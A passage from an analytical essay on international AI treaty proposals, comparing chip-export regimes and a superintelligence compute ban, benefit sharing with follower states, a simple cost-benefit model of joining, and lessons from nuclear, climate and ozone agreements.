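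Chips could also help to verify their own location. For example, a server in Frankfurt could send a chip a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply from a chip 200 kilometres away can arrive in about two milliseconds, while a reply from 8,000 kilometres away takes at least 80. A smuggler could delay the reply but not speed it up, so a distant chip can't be made to appear closer than it is.

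Like the IAEA, the agency would have two jobs. The second would be to widen access to AI through training, compute and joint projects. Of the three drafts, this one comes closest to trading restraint for access. It would also give Indonesia a published standard to meet, instead of the terms Washington now negotiates with each buyer. But Belfield gives no figure for how much help the agency should provide.

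The agreement would need only a few members to start, since the main suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks it would probably begin without China. That makes it a form of alliance security that outsiders can later join, and he concedes that it might encourage smuggling, create a hierarchy and look hostile to Beijing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a paper led by researchers in China and Britain, argues that export controls already make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. Belfield replies that the controls exist anyway, and that his version at least lets a country earn an exemption. That was a good reply in 2024, but it becomes weaker with every advanced chip that Huawei can sell abroad, because a certificate is worth less to a buyer who has another supplier.

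#### The superintelligence agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for V3. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent would have to keep them at a declared site, where inspectors could check how the chips were being used. The draft also restricts research that would make training more efficient. The technical body could allow exceptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars.

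Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present. At the rental price above, the smallest of these runs would cost $7,000. Unless the technical body had exempted such work, a university in Nairobi that wanted to spend $20,000 adapting a model to Swahili would have to wait for both inspectors to arrive, and they would cost far more than the training.

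In one respect the draft is fairer than the NPT, because the leaders would have to stop too. It is less fair in most others:

- The United States and China would form the Executive Council, each with a veto. They could amend the agreement by themselves, whereas an amendment to the NPT needs a majority of all members.
- A surprise inspection would need the Council's consensus, so either country could block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence agencies to fill the gap.
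- Between 50 and 100 models above the limit already existed by mid-2025, and their owners could go on using them and so keep their lead.
- A state that left would have to hand over or destroy its large chip clusters during a year's notice. An NPT member can leave after three months and keep its reactors.

Members could buy chips with a presumption of approval, but would need the Council's consent to buy the machines that make them. Only Council members would pay towards the regular budget. The proposed treaty has no article on sharing models, money or compute, and Scher and colleagues mention pooled resources only in an earlier, voluntary stage of their plan. States that stayed out would be denied chips, and might face sabotage or air strikes if they tried to build superintelligence. For many governments this would be closer to an ultimatum than a bargain, although Scher and colleagues would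 answer that a danger to everyone's life justifies an ultimatum.

### What the followers could receive

A treaty that offered a benefit in return for restraint would have to specify the benefit. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, compares ways to share benefits. The summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis lists three: sharing resources, profits and access to models. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* uses almost the same categories and considers whether each would strengthen cooperation on governance. The three approaches differ a lot in how easily they could spread a dangerous capability.

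Resources include chips, computing time, data and training for engineers. They are the most useful kind of access for a country that wants to build its own AI, which also makes them the riskiest to share. Chips used to adapt a model to Amharic this year could be used to remove another model's safeguards next year. Renting out compute is safer than shipping chips, because the owner can see unusual use and stop it. Belfield describes another compromise, exporting chips that exchange data too slowly to work together in a large cluster. This limit would barely affect a hospital that only runs finished models, but it would hinder a university that wanted to train one.

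A donor could instead host the model and give the recipient access to it. The donor can then watch for misuse and cut off a user who asks for help with a pathogen. Some users will still trick the model, and others may use its outputs to train their own, so the capability can leak even if the weights stay on the donor's servers. But a recipient that fears being cut off would prefer downloadable weights, which nobody can take back. One workable mixture would be to share the weights of older models that have proved reasonably safe and offer hosted access to the newest.

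Money carries the least direct risk, although a government could spend it on chips. It does little to make a country more independent, since a ministry with a larger budget still buys its AI from the same few companies. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) mentions the Windfall Clause, a proposal for companies to promise a share of any extraordinarily large profits. Companies would pay nothing until those profits arrive, so a finance minister who has to decide this year can't count on much from it.

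Independence and risk tend to rise together. Negotiators could not avoid this problem with reactors either, and suppliers responded to India's nuclear test by sharing less with everyone.

### When would a state join?

A middle-income state that has no frontier developer but hopes to have one would gain some safety (S) and receive benefits (B) by joining a treaty, but would give up some development (D). It would join if S + B > D. The numbers that follow are invented and are in billions of dollars a year.

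Suppose S is 2, the transfer B is 3 and D is 6. By joining, the state gains 5 (S + B) and loses 6 (D), so it stays out. If the leaders raise B to 5, the state gains 7 and signs.

If the state believes the transfer will arrive only with probability q, the condition becomes 2 + 5q > 6, so q must be above 0.8. A state that puts q at 0.6 values the promised 5 at only 3, so it stays out again. The leaders could promise 7 instead, which gives 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.2. Or they could keep the total at 5 but deliver 3 of it in advance, which also gives 2 + 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2. Leaders who intend to keep their promise would transfer less by delivering early, 5 rather than 7.

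S counts only the extra safety that a state's own membership brings. It is small here because this state is safer if the United States and China stop building dangerous models, whether or not it joins. Most small states are in this position, so an appeal to common danger will persuade fewer of them than one might hope.

Leaders can also make joining worthwhile without a larger transfer by denying chips to non-members, because staying out then no longer preserves the development that the state wanted to protect. If the denial would cut that development from 6 to 3, a transfer of 2 is enough, because 2 + 2 > 3. Belfield's agreement and the superintelligence draft both rely on this effect. It saves the leaders money, but a government that joined because it had no alternative has a strong reason to leave when it finds one.

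A leading state gives up much more than a follower, pays for the transfers, and gains safety mainly if its rival stops too. Suppose the rival's compliance would be worth 200 to the leader, the leader would lose 100 by restraining itself, and it alone pays ten followers a total of T. If the rival complies with probability r, the leader joins when 200r > 100 + T.

| How the leader pays | Value to each follower | Cost to the leader (T) | Lowest r at which it joins |
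| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No transfer | 0 | 0 | just above 0.50 |
| Access to its models | 5 | 10 | just above 0.55 |
| Cash | 5 | 50 | just above 0.75 |

A leader that puts r at 0.7 would accept the deal with model access and refuse the one with cash, though the followers value the two equally. Serving one more country costs a model's owner relatively little, so negotiators are likely to settle on access even where recipients would prefer money or chips. Better inspection would help more than either access or cash, because it raises r directly.

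The estimate of danger matters most. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely might value the rival's compliance at 20 instead of 200, and then no value of r is high enough. How much the leader gives up through restraint is also open to dispute. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, treat a national project to reach advanced AI first and control it alone as the leader's main alternative, and they rate its risks of war, loss of control and lasting tyranny as high. If they are right, a good part of the 100 that the leader thinks it is giving up depends on a gamble it would probably lose. A president who expects to win the race will disagree, and transfers to Kenya or Indonesia would not change that.

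### How far the nuclear analogy holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has countless civilian uses, that private companies develop it, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, since a nuclear policy that would fail for AI also offers a lesson. That is fair, but a treaty also needs something that can be counted.

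Nuclear inspectors can tell fuel for power stations from material for bombs by measuring enrichment, because most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent and a bomb usually needs about 90. There is no equivalent measurement for AI models, since the same model may both teach chemistry and help to make nerve gas. All three drafts use compute as a substitute, but it shows only that a model might be dangerous.

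Copying is a harder problem, because anyone with a stolen model can duplicate it in minutes, whereas a country that wants a second bomb has to produce more material. The compute needed to train a model also keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls threefold each year for a given capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, which is below the level their proposal would monitor. The minimum amount of uranium needed for a bomb is much more firmly fixed by physics. They therefore want to restrict research, which would intrude on science far more than most governments have ever accepted.

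Belfield answers that training requires physical infrastructure, even though the resulting model is not physical. He expected a frontier run in 2030 to need tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and five gigawatts of power, which is hard to hide. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. This argument is convincing for the newest models but less so for last year's, which others can soon reproduce or download. A treaty could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps long enough to prepare defences, but probably could not confine it for decades as the NPT has confined nuclear weapons.

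Governments can apply a treaty to an industry even when private companies own it. Companies own most of the world's chemical plants, and Congress passed a law in 1998 to make American ones comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. That convention still has no inspectors. AI companies have similar secrets and at least as much influence.

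The last objection is that the NPT made a temporary lead permanent. An earlier American proposal, the Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority. It failed for much the same reason, because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Hatz cites work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. On this account, the superpowers made the deal for their own reasons and offered other countries access in return for accepting it. Pakistan's government, which already worries about gatekeeping, would see an AI treaty that began with the United States and China the same way.

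A proposal called Chips for Peace would make sharing a core duty from the start. As Hatz describes it, members would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly, and restrict non-members' access to chips and other inputs. This combines the same elements as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but without giving some members privileged status. It would still need quantities and dates to avoid the weakness of that treaty's Article VI, which sets no targets or deadlines for disarmament.

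### Duties that grow with capability

Under the UN climate convention of 1992, by contrast, countries act according to their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle by setting binding emissions targets for a fixed list of richer countries and none for developing ones. The United States never ratified it, partly because China had no target, and within about a decade China was the world's largest emitter.

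Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, a developing country got ten extra years to comply if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main harmful chemicals per person a year. Richer members paid into a fund that covered the extra cost of switching to substitutes, and members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Every UN member state eventually joined.

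An AI treaty could copy much of this but use a limit on compute per person instead of a list of countries. The largest developers could finance the fund in proportion to the compute they use.

Extra time, however, would not work for the most dangerous models. A small country that kept using ozone-depleting chemicals for ten years did a little harm, but a single model that escaped control could harm everyone, wherever it was developed. The ceiling therefore has to be the same for all. Poorer countries could file simpler reports and be compensated for what they lose under the ceiling, but they could not be exempt from it. The compensation might have to continue for as long as the ceiling does, because frontier models, unlike the chemicals in refrigerators, have no substitute.

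Follower countries that restrain their AI development in exchange for a share of the benefits have good reason to doubt that the leaders would keep providing it. In 2009 rich countries promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they did not reach that sum until 2022. A follower that stopped receiving its share under an AI treaty could threaten to resume development, but carrying out the threat would endanger itself along with everyone else. It would be safer for the leaders to deposit several years' worth of money and computing time with a neutral body before the followers' duties begin.
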